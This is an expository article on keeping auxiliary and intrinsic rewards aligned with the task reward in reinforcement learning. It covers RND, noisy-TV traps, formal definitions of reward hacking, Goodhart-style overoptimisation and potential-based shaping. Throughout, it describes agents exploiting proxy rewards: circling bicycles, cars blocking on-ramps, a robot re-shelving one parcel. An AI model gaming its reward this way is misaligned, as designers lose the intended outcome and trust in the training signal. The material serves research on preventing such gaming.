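# Keeping auxiliary rewards aligned with the task reward in reinforcement learning

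## Why extra rewards are added and how they mislead an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A person chooses the task reward, which defines the job. In a video game it is usually the score, and for a warehouse robot it might be one point for each parcel placed on the right shelf. The agent's total task reward measures how well it does the job. Often, though, the task reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn from it, so designers add a second reward, such as a bonus for moving in the right direction or reaching somewhere new. This extra reward helps as long as the agent comes across the task reward while collecting it. It misleads the agent when it is easier to collect somewhere else, because training maximises the sum of the two rewards without distinguishing the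 one that defines the task from the one added to help.

### States, policies and returns

The standard model of this setting is the Markov decision process. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) lists its six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. At each step the agent observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives the reward $r(s,a)$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

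A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it assigns a probability to each action. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a delayed reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward a hundred steps away counts for almost nothing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37%. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. Since a return is one reward plus the discounted return from the next state, the value function satisfies a recursion called the Bellman equation, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[r(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')]$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in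 any state.

To keep the two kinds of reward apart, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, write $r^E$ for the task reward (the E stands for "extrinsic") and judge the agent by its task return alone:

$$J_E(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r^E_t\Big]$$

An auxiliary reward is any reward that a designer adds to this one to help learning. It may be a hand-written hint or the output of a learned model. If the agent computes it from its own experience, usually as a measure of novelty or surprise, it goes by the name of intrinsic reward or exploration bonus. Writing $r^I$ for the auxiliary reward and $\lambda \ge 0$ for its weight, training now maximises the mixed objective:

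$$J_{E+I}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r^E_t + \lambda r^I_t\big)\Big]$$

A policy that maximises $J_{E+I}$ need not maximise $J_E$.

### Sparse rewards and how RND fills the gap

An agent that starts by acting at random can only learn from rewards it happens to find. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a character crosses rooms full of traps, picks up keys and opens doors, and the rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) reports that random play takes a few hundred thousand steps, on average, to reach the first room's key and a few million to leave that room. Designing a denser reward for each game is rarely practical, but a bonus for novelty is a general-purpose substitute. The agent can earn this bonus from the first step, and seeking it leads the agent to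 new places where it may find the task reward.

In a small environment the agent can count its visits $n(s)$ to each state and receive a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. With images as input, counting breaks down because almost no screen appears twice. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in the same paper, replaces the count with a prediction error. Two neural networks receive the same observation $x$. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and it turns $x$ into a vector of numbers. The predictor network $\hat f$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, trains on the observations the agent has gathered so far, and its only job is to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the squared error:

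$$r^I = \lVert \hat f(x;\theta) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The target assigns each screen a fixed, meaningless output. Neural networks predict more accurately on inputs that resemble their training data, so the predictor's error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent revisits them. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The more images of that digit it trained on, the lower its error on new ones.

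Adding RND to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, raised the average final score from 2,497 to 8,152 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game that motivated the method. The average human player scored 4,753. Agents trained on the bonus alone still found more than half of the rooms.

That last result may be partly due to how people design games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for "curiosity", the error in predicting the consequences of their own actions. With the best features tested, these agents outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for instance, the pattern of bricks gets harder to predict as the ball hits more of them, so a curious agent scores points as a by-product. Game designers place novelty along the path of progress, and the researchers suspect that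 this explains much of the agreement between curiosity and score. But in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play.

### A choice between the task and a bonus

A single decision is enough to show how the mixed objective goes wrong. Set the discount at 0.9 and let the agent choose once between path A and room B. Path A gives nothing on the first step and a task reward of 1 on the second, and then the episode ends. Room B gives no task reward at all, but it gives a bonus $c$ on every step forever, where $c$ already includes the weight $\lambda$. The two options are worth:

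$$V_A = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9, \qquad V_B = c\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = \frac{c}{1-0.9} = 10c$$

Once $c$ exceeds 0.09, the best policy under the mixed objective is to enter room B, and the task return drops from 0.9 to 0. Even a bonus much smaller than the task reward can cause this. At $c = 0.1$, the bonus is a tenth of the size of the task reward, but room B still has the higher mixed return, 1 compared with 0.9. Better training would not help, because the agent has already found the best policy for the mixed objective.

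For a general discount the threshold is $\gamma(1-\gamma)$, which falls to about 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This is a problem because tasks with distant rewards need a high discount, at which even a small perpetual bonus can outweigh the task reward. The threshold also assumes that the bonus stays constant. If the bonus halved on every step, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ room B would be worth only about $1.8c$, and the threshold would rise to 0.495.

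In this example, we can see that $c$ must stay below 0.09, but in a real task the corresponding limit is unknown. According to Chen and colleagues, the usual practice is to search over values of $\lambda$, even though the best value differs between tasks (RND helps in *Montezuma's Revenge* and hurts in *James Bond*) and can change during training. Two mathematical tools offer a more systematic approach.

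One approach is to constrain the agent, which still maximises $J_{E+I}$ but only among policies whose task return at least matches that of a reference policy. A standard way to enforce this constraint is with a Lagrange multiplier $\alpha \ge 0$, an adjustable extra weight on the task reward. The multiplier rises while the policy's task return is below the reference policy's and falls while it is above. If path A is the reference and $c = 0.2$, room B is worth 2 and path A is worth $0.9(1+\alpha)$, so the agent returns to path A once $\alpha$ passes about 1.22.

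The other is a bilevel problem, which nests one optimisation inside another. The inner optimisation trains a policy on the mixed objective with the auxiliary reward held fixed. The outer optimisation adjusts the auxiliary reward and scores each version by the task return of the resulting policy. If $c$ is the outer variable, the inner solution is path A when $c$ is below 0.09 and room B when it is above. Path A gives an outer score of 0.9 and room B gives 0, so any $c$ below 0.09 solves the outer problem.

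### Circling bicycles, noisy televisions and dancing with skulls

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the passage and illustrates the problem with a short row of states. Each step has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. If an extra reward of 3 is added for each step toward the goal, a step forward yields 2 and a step back still yields -1, so each round trip yields 1. With no discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever eventually collects more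 reward than any agent that goes to the goal.

Bonuses for surprise can also mislead an agent. Suppose the bonus is the error in predicting the next observation, and the environment contains a television showing static. No model can learn to predict static, so the error never shrinks and the agent can keep collecting the bonus by watching. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work, where the first proposed remedy was to reward a fall in the prediction error instead of its size. In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a 3D maze and gave the agent the remote control. Learning slowed sharply, though some agents recovered.

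Randomness in the game itself can trap an agent just as the television does. Many Atari experiments use "sticky actions", which repeat the agent's previous action at random. For the RND paper, Burda and colleagues trained a comparison agent whose bonus was the error in predicting features of the next screen. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the random repeats make it impossible to predict which room comes next when the agent is near the boundary. Its final score was 400, compared with 2,497 for the agent with no bonus.

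RND was designed to avoid this. The target's output is a fixed function of the screen, so the predictor can in principle learn it, however random the process that produced the screen. But if every burst of static is a pattern absent from the predictor's training, the input stays novel. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that RND fell into the same trap as plain prediction-error curiosity when given raw television pixels. Giving RND the agent's state instead of the pixels removed that trap, but late in training the agent still spent only 52.8% of its time in the half of the environment where there was something to learn.

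This distraction may reduce task performance only slightly. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares PPO plus RND with SGCRL, a method that trains an agent to reach a given goal. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the television room as the SGCRL agent, and kept doing so after it had found the goal. The television lowered the RND agent's success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for SGCRL. Researchers are still studying the problem. *CIG* (2026), for example, tests exploration methods on screens that refresh when the agent takes a certain action, so the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears.

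In *Montezuma's Revenge*, once RND agents had collected all the task reward they could reliably get, they often settled into repeatedly interacting with dangerous objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They tentatively suggest that such interactions are hard to bring about, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and the predictor continues to predict them poorly.

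RND more than tripled PPO's score in this game, so the agent's dancing with skulls doesn't prove that the bonus did net harm. It does suggest that the bonus controls the agent's behaviour when no further task reward is within easy reach. The bonus was also usually too weak to get the agent through the level's last two doors. To open them, the agent has to save two of the four keys and give up the immediate reward for opening easier doors.

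### Which bonuses keep paying for known randomness

These cases come from particular algorithms in particular environments, so it is hard to tell whether a bad reward or bad luck in training is responsible. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove what the best possible policy does under each reward, regardless of how the agent is trained.

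Their main example is a machine whose alarm either rings once, at a time the agent cannot know in advance, or never rings. At startup the agent picks one of two permanent modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display off. Play mode keeps the display on, showing digits and colours in response to button presses according to a random rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

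Inspection explores better than play under the paper's formal definition. One policy explores at least as well as another if its record of actions and observations, with some added randomness, can reproduce the records the other policy would produce, to any desired accuracy and in every possible world. A record from inspection mode can reproduce play mode's records because anyone who knows the display's rule can simulate the display. The reverse is impossible because silence in play mode, however long it has lasted, is consistent with both an alarm that comes later and an alarm that never comes, so a guess at the missing answer will be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds.

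Several common intrinsic rewards nonetheless lead the agent to choose play mode. Four rewards for changes in belief lead it to choose inspection. In a further test of those four, the agent can either learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one after another and never learn the fourth.

| Intrinsic reward | What earns it | Best policy on the alarm machine | Best policy on the four bits |
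|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus | Observations seen rarely so far | Play, for any horizon of 64 steps or more | – |
| Shannon and Square prediction rewards | Observations that are hard to forecast | Play, at every discount below 1 | – |
| Empowerment | Influence of actions on a later observation | Play, at every discount below 1 | – |
| Information gain and Brier gain | Change in beliefs about which world is real | Inspect, at every discount below 1 | All four at once |
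| Hellinger and Absolute rewards | Change in beliefs, by other distance measures | Inspect, at every discount below 1 | Three in sequence, at discounts of 0.9 and above |

The pseudo-count and prediction rewards fail for the same reason as in the noisy-television problem, but the display is a purer case because it has no hidden mechanism to discover. For the prediction rewards, making the agent more patient does not help, since the result holds however close the discount is to 1. Rewards for belief change avoid this failure because the display never changes a belief about the alarm. However, the Hellinger and Absolute rewards can total more over several small updates than over one large one, so they favour learning less in stages over learning more at once.

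Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts with positive probability on each, every strict improvement in exploration raises both total undiscounted information gain and total Brier gain. The theorem does not cover the alarm machine, which has infinitely many possible worlds, one for each possible delay. In that case, undiscounted information gain is two bits for every policy, so it no longer favours inspection.

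The analysis concerns exact optima, which a real training run may never reach, and it does not cover RND. It also ranks policies by what they find out and not by their task return, so a reward that passes can still lead an agent away from the task. Because the information totals two bits, a bonus with weight $\lambda$ on the alarm machine can add at most $2\lambda$ in expectation, so at any weight below 0.45 it could not exceed the 0.9 from path A. The prediction rewards have no such limit, because the display keeps producing reward for as long as the agent presses the buttons, and only the discount keeps the total finite.

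## Saying precisely what it means for two rewards to agree

Agreement between a bonus and the task reward can mean anything from ranking every policy identically to producing a policy no worse than the one already in use. The table gives five requirements, roughly from strongest to weakest. In the formulas, $\hat\pi$ is any policy that maximises the mixed objective, $\pi_k$ is the agent's policy after $k$ training steps, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a chosen reference policy. The last column returns to the choice between path A, with a task return of 0.9, and room B, which gives only a bonus $c$ on every step.

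| Requirement | Formula | A or B, once $c$ exceeds 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Same ordering of all policies | $J_E(\pi) > J_E(\pi') \iff J_{E+I}(\pi) > J_{E+I}(\pi')$ | Fails: the ordering reverses |
| Same optimal policies | $\arg\max J_{E+I} = \arg\max J_E$ | Fails: B replaces A |
| Bounded loss of task return | $J_E(\hat\pi) \ge \max J_E - \varepsilon$ | Fails for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.9 |
| Exact agreement in the limit of training | $\lim_{k\to\infty} \pi_k \in \arg\max J_E$ | Fails if $c$ stays fixed; can hold if $c$ later fades below 0.09 |
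| No loss relative to a reference policy | $J_E(\hat\pi) \ge J_E(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Fails if the reference policy ever takes path A |

A bonus that preserves the ordering also preserves the optimal policies, so the loss is zero. The weaker conditions are harder to rank. A bounded loss can leave a permanent gap of up to $\varepsilon$, while agreement in the limit eventually closes the gap but does not cap the loss at any particular step. Matching a reference policy is only as demanding as the reference. If the reference policy always enters room B, its task return is 0, so any policy matches it.

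With two options, the definitions of agreement all fail at the same value, $c = 0.09$. An agent that enters room B with probability $p$ has a task return of $0.9(1-p)$ and a mixed return of $0.9 + p(10c - 0.9)$. The task return always falls as $p$ rises. The mixed return also falls when $c < 0.09$, but it rises when $c > 0.09$. At $c = 0.09$ the mixed return is 0.9 for every $p$, so training on it does not favor path A.

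If the agent has a third option, a dead end D that gives no reward of either kind, the task and mixed rewards have the same optimal choice but rank the options differently. At $c = 0.05$, the mixed returns are 0.9 for path A, 0.5 for room B and 0 for D. Path A is still the only optimal choice, but B has a higher mixed return than D even though they tie on task return.

### Why almost every pair of rewards is hackable

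It might seem enough for a bonus to break ties like this one, as long as it never reverses a preference. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that no improvement on one can lower the other. Two rewards are always unhackable if they are equivalent, meaning that they order all the policies identically, or if at least one is trivial, meaning that every policy in the set earns the same return under it. The mixed reward is trivial at $c = 0.09$.

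Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, no other pair passes. The proof relies on visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and action is the discounted number of times it is expected to take that action in that state. Its return is the sum of each visit count times the corresponding reward, so return is a linear function of visit counts. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

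1. Start from a policy that gives every action some positive probability. Small changes to those probabilities can shift its visit counts in every direction the environment allows, so the policy sits at the centre of a small ball of achievable visit counts.
2. For each non-trivial reward, the points with the same return as that policy form a flat surface through the centre of the ball. If the two rewards have different surfaces, the surfaces cross and cut the ball into four wedges. In one wedge the first return is higher and the second is lower, so the pair is hackable.
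3. An unhackable pair must therefore share one surface. By linearity, any two policies that tie under one reward then tie under the other, even if they lie far from the ball.
4. The rewards must also increase on the same side of the surface, since otherwise every improvement on one would be a loss on the other. So they order all policies identically.

So unless the bonus cancels every difference between policies, it either preserves the entire ordering or creates a hackable pair. Potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for changes in a score attached to states, preserves the ordering because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The rewards in the dead-end example are hackable even at $c = 0.05$. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between path A and the dead end, its task return and mixed return are both 0.45. Switching to room B raises the mixed return to 0.5 but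 lowers the task return to 0.

Restricting the policy set helps only if the restriction is severe. Skalse and colleagues considered keeping only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. Both sets still contain a small ball of policies, so the proof applies to them unchanged. A finite set contains no ball. If it contains two policies with different visit counts, an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent always exists. We can find one by gradually changing the reward until the first pair of policies is about to swap order. At that point the two policies tie, so the reward has lost a distinction without reversing any.

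The three fixed choices A, B and D are such a finite set, and at $c = 0.05$ the pair is unhackable over them. The paper's example is a robot that cleans or skips each of three rooms, which its owner values equally. The robot's reward is unhackable if it counts only the attic and bedroom, but hackable if it counts only the attic, because cleaning the attic would then earn more than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. But algorithms such as PPO search over stochastic policies, so the finite case offers them little protection.

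A reward can be hackable without being hacked. At $c = 0.05$ the best policy is still path A, so an agent that trains to the optimum loses nothing. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts reversals that an agent would almost never encounter in training. For example, a policy that solved climate change would score badly on washing dishes and very well on what people want, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find it.

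### How task return can rise and then fall

Whether training reaches a reversal depends on the route it takes. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied that route in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* for an agent trained on a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. Goodhart's law is the informal rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. When an auxiliary reward is added to the task reward, the mixed reward is the proxy and the task reward is the true reward.

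The visit counts of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each reward is a direction in this space, and training on it moves the policy's visit counts as far as possible in that direction. We can measure how well two rewards agree by removing any component that doesn't affect how policies rank, then taking the angle between what remains. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

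If the angle is below 90° and training starts inside the solid, the true return rises at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face in the direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true return. Each further face changes the policy's direction again and reduces the proxy gained per unit of distance.

The three-way choice shows this at $c = 0.1$, where the mixed returns are 0.9 for path A, 1 for room B and 0 for the dead end. Suppose the agent starts by choosing among them with equal probability, for a task return of 0.3. The steepest way to raise the mixed return is to move probability from the dead end to the other two, with slightly more going to B. The task return rises to about 0.43 by the time the dead end's probability reaches zero, which puts the policy on the face. After that, only moving probability from A to B raises the mixed return,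 and this lowers the task return to 0.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. A step at angle $\varphi$ to the proxy could then be at an angle as large as $\varphi + \theta$ to the true reward. Past 90° the step may lower the true return. That happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$, so training should stop at the first step where

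$$\frac{J_{E+I}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{E+I}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin\theta \, \lVert M r^{E+I} \rVert$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the vector of visit counts of policy $\pi_i$, $r^{E+I}$ is the mixed reward and $M$ removes the irrelevant component. The left side is the rate at which the proxy reward increases per unit of distance, and the norm on the right is the maximum possible rate. At $\theta = 30°$, training stops once the rate falls below half of that maximum.

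In the three-way example, the angle between the choice probabilities' payoffs is about 65°, so the threshold is 91% of the steepest slope. Moving from A to B reaches only about 9% of that slope, and the rule stops the agent at a task return of 0.43. This avoids the collapse but also gives up the 0.9 from path A.

The experiments showed the same trade-off. The researchers generated 30,400 cases from small grids, trees and random environments, with proxies at varying angles to the true reward. In 19.3% of these cases, the true return rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule is pessimistic by design because it stops as soon as the return on any reward within the assumed angle of the proxy could start to fall. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer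 underestimates that angle.

The paper also bounds the loss. If both rewards have length 1 and $\Omega$ is the polytope, then after $n$ steps of steepest ascent

$$\max J_E - J_E(\pi_n) \le \text{diameter}(\Omega) - \lVert \eta_n - \eta_0 \rVert \cos\theta$$

This is a loose bound. Even at $\theta = 0$ it reaches zero only if training crosses the full width of the polytope.

This theory assumes the true reward is unknown, but someone adding a bonus can measure the task return during training and stop when it drops. This works only after the agent has found enough task reward to measure, and designers usually add a bonus because the agent hasn't yet found enough.

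### Agreement where a reference policy goes

An angle between two rewards counts every state and action equally, including ones no sensible policy would reach. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires agreement only over the states and actions that a base policy visits. A reward counts as a proxy only if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive there. The base policy also serves as the reference policy, so hacking has occurred if a policy trained on the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

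One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. After training on speed alone, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

How much true return is at risk depends on how far the new policy strays from the base policy's visits. With $\Delta J$ for the gain in return over the base policy, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to make it an average per step, the bound is

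$$\frac{\Delta J_E}{\sigma_E} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{E+I}}{\sigma_{E+I}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy, and $\mu$ is the share of discounted time a policy spends on each state and action. The proof rescales both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1, then splits the proxy into $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. The square-root term is the Cauchy–Schwarz limit on how much the remainder can contribute when $\mu$ differs from that of the base policy.

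For example, a correlation of 0.8 and a $\chi^2$ of 0.25 give a square-root term of 0.3. A policy that raises the mixed return by 0.4 standard deviations must then raise the task return by at least 0.125. If the mixed return rises by less than 0.3, the bound does not rule out a loss. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

A more common penalty, which is easier to compute, compares action probabilities state by state. It can stay small even when the states visited change a lot, because small changes in behaviour add up over time. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with a construction that includes a good state and a bad state, where the agent can move from the good one to the bad one but cannot return. Suppose the discount is 0.99, the agent starts in the good state, and the probability of leaving it at each step is 1% under the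 base policy and 2% under the new policy. The share of discounted time in the bad state then rises from about 50% to 66%. The $\chi^2$ divergence between the action probabilities in the good state is only 0.01, compared with 0.11 between the visits. As the discount approaches 1 and the leaving probabilities shrink in proportion, the divergence between actions vanishes while the extra time in the bad state stays at about a sixth. No fixed weight on an action penalty can prevent this extra time in the bad state in every environment. The two penalties are the same when an episode is a single action, as in the usual way of training language models on human preferences.

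In the experiments, the penalty on state-action visits did better than the penalty on actions in all four environments where the two differ. One was a simulator of insulin dosing for diabetes, with a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy's true return was -72.6 thousand, and training on the proxy with no penalty lowered it to -599 thousand. The $\chi^2$ penalty gave -74.8 thousand when applied to actions, slightly worse than the base policy, and -47.6 thousand when applied to visits. Training directly on the true reward gave -43.4 thousand. In a pandemic simulator, the visit penalty improved the return only from -12.26 to -11.17, while training on the true reward reached -2.65. The penalty results use the weight that gave each method its highest true return. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess that weight.

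This theory fits exploration bonuses poorly. The bound requires the new policy to stay within the states and actions that the base policy ever visits, while a novelty bonus is meant to take the agent outside them. If the base policy never finds the task reward, $\sigma_E$ is zero and the correlation is undefined. The approach suits a designer who already has a competent policy and wants to improve it.

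### What existing methods guarantee

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sorts published methods by the strongest property established for each. The counts below cover 21 entries in which the auxiliary reward changes during training. They add up to 22 because one entry has different guarantees in two settings.

| Class | What is established | Entries |
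|---|---|---|
| G1 | Exact preservation of the optimal policies, under stated assumptions | 6 |
| G2 | Exact agreement in the limit of training | 1 |
| G3 | Another formal result, such as an approximate or local one | 4 |
| G4 | No such proof, but the method uses measured task performance to adjust the auxiliary reward | 5 |
| G5 | Neither a proof nor such a check | 6 |

A proof that the loss is bounded, or that there is no loss relative to a reference policy, would belong in G3. RND is in G5 with other plain novelty bonuses.

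None of the 21 entries both adjusts its auxiliary reward by measured return and preserves the optimal policies exactly. Of the six that use measured performance, five are in G4 and one is in G3. Bahrpeyma presents this as a pattern in the methods reviewed and does not prove the combination impossible.

A G1 label applies only to the mathematical form of the auxiliary reward, and a program that uses neural networks and replays old experience may break the theorem's assumptions. The label also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn quickly, or that it will reach an optimal policy at all. The proof behind a label can also be wrong. Bahrpeyma moved one advice-based method from G1 to G5 after later work found an error in the method's invariance argument.

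### When the task reward is itself a stand-in

All of these classes are defined relative to the task reward as written. Suppose the warehouse robot gets a point each time it places a parcel on the right shelf, and nothing stops it from taking the parcel down and putting it back. The best policy may then be to remove and replace the same parcel forever, and a bonus with a perfect G1 guarantee would preserve that policy.

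Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about narrow tasks in general. If a narrow task's reward is a proxy for people's broader values, their theorem implies that the pair is hackable unless both rewards order all policies identically, which a narrow reward will not do. Angles give a rough idea of how the errors combine. If the task reward is 20° from the real goal and the mixed reward is 10° from the task reward, the mixed reward may be as much as 30° from the goal. A perfectly safe bonus would remove only the 10° error, leaving the mixed reward 20° from the goal.

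When the task reward is flawed, a safe bonus can make the outcome worse. The bonus is meant to help the agent get closer to the optimum of the task reward, and further optimisation of a flawed reward can drive the agent away from the goal. For example, a bonus that speeds up learning might lead the robot to discover the shuffle at a point in training when a slower learner would still be delivering parcels.

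The correlation bound offers some protection here because it can be used without writing down the true reward. The true reward can therefore be the real goal, with the task reward or the mixed reward as the proxy. Someone would still have to estimate the correlation, for instance by judging a sample of the base policy's behaviour, and the base policy would have to be acceptable.

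## Rewriting a bonus so that it cancels out

An agent can't profit from a bonus that comes to the same total whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to build one. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with higher numbers for states that seem closer to success. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns a shaping reward of

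$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that adding this bonus to the task reward does not change which policies are optimal.

The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice with the same discount, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel and the sum telescopes. If the discount is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Since the agent does not choose where it starts, every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

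In the choice between path A and room B, suppose the designer wrongly believes that room B is promising and gives it a potential of 2, with 0 everywhere else. Entering the room pays $0.9 \times 2 - 0 = 1.8$. Each later step there costs 0.2, because $0.9 \times 2 - 2 = -0.2$. The discounted total is

$$1.8 - 0.2\,(0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 1.8 - 1.8 = 0$$

Path A is still worth 0.9 and room B is still worth 0. The same method also fixes the problem of the circling bicycle. In Klassen's short row of states, potentials that rise by 3 per state add 3 to the reward for a step toward the goal and subtract 3 for a step back. A round trip then has a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

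The cancellation also holds for individual actions. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. Shaping lowers $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action available in that state, so the ranking of the actions does not change. Because the shift is also the same for every policy, a policy falls short of the best shaped return by the same amount as it falls short of the best task return.

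### Is potential-based shaping the only safe form?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without the potential-based form makes the agent choose wrongly for some environment and task reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a version of the proof that starts with two routes from one state whose shaping totals differ by some amount $\Delta$. It then uses a task reward that favours the route with the lower total by $\Delta/2$. Adding the shaping reward puts the other route ahead by $\Delta/2$.

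A bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless for a particular task reward. The bonus of 0.05 per step in room B is one example, because path A remains the best choice. But if the task reward at the end of path A were 0.5 instead of 1, path A would be worth 0.45, and the agent would choose room B, where the bonus totals 0.5. The converse applies when a designer wants one bonus to be safe for every task reward.

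The result also applies to a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works, and the original abstract allows that further assumptions could change it. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) considers a designer who knows that some moves are impossible. For example, the designer may know that an agent on a grid can't jump across the map, but not where the walls are. The paper shows that potential-based shaping is still the only additive reward that is safe for every task reward and every environment consistent with that knowledge. The proof's one condition is that wherever a state might lead to two different next states, the designer can't rule out that the agent has a separate action for reaching each.

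When a particular task is fully known, more reward changes are safe, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all of them. Someone adding an exploration bonus rarely knows the task that well, so in practice they choose between the potential-based form and some weaker guarantee.

### Episodes that end and potentials that change

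The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes only if the episode never ends. If the environment stops every episode after five steps, an agent in room B keeps $0.9^5 \times 2 = 1.18$, which is more than path A's 0.9, so the guarantee no longer holds. Grześ (2017) restored it by setting the potential to zero at the last step of the episode, whichever state the agent is in and whenever the episode ends. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes this result. With this change, the agent in room B loses 2 instead of 0.2 on the fifth step, and the total is zero again.

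Designers may also want to revise the potential during training as they or the agent learn more. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that this is safe if each potential carries the time at which it was in force:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

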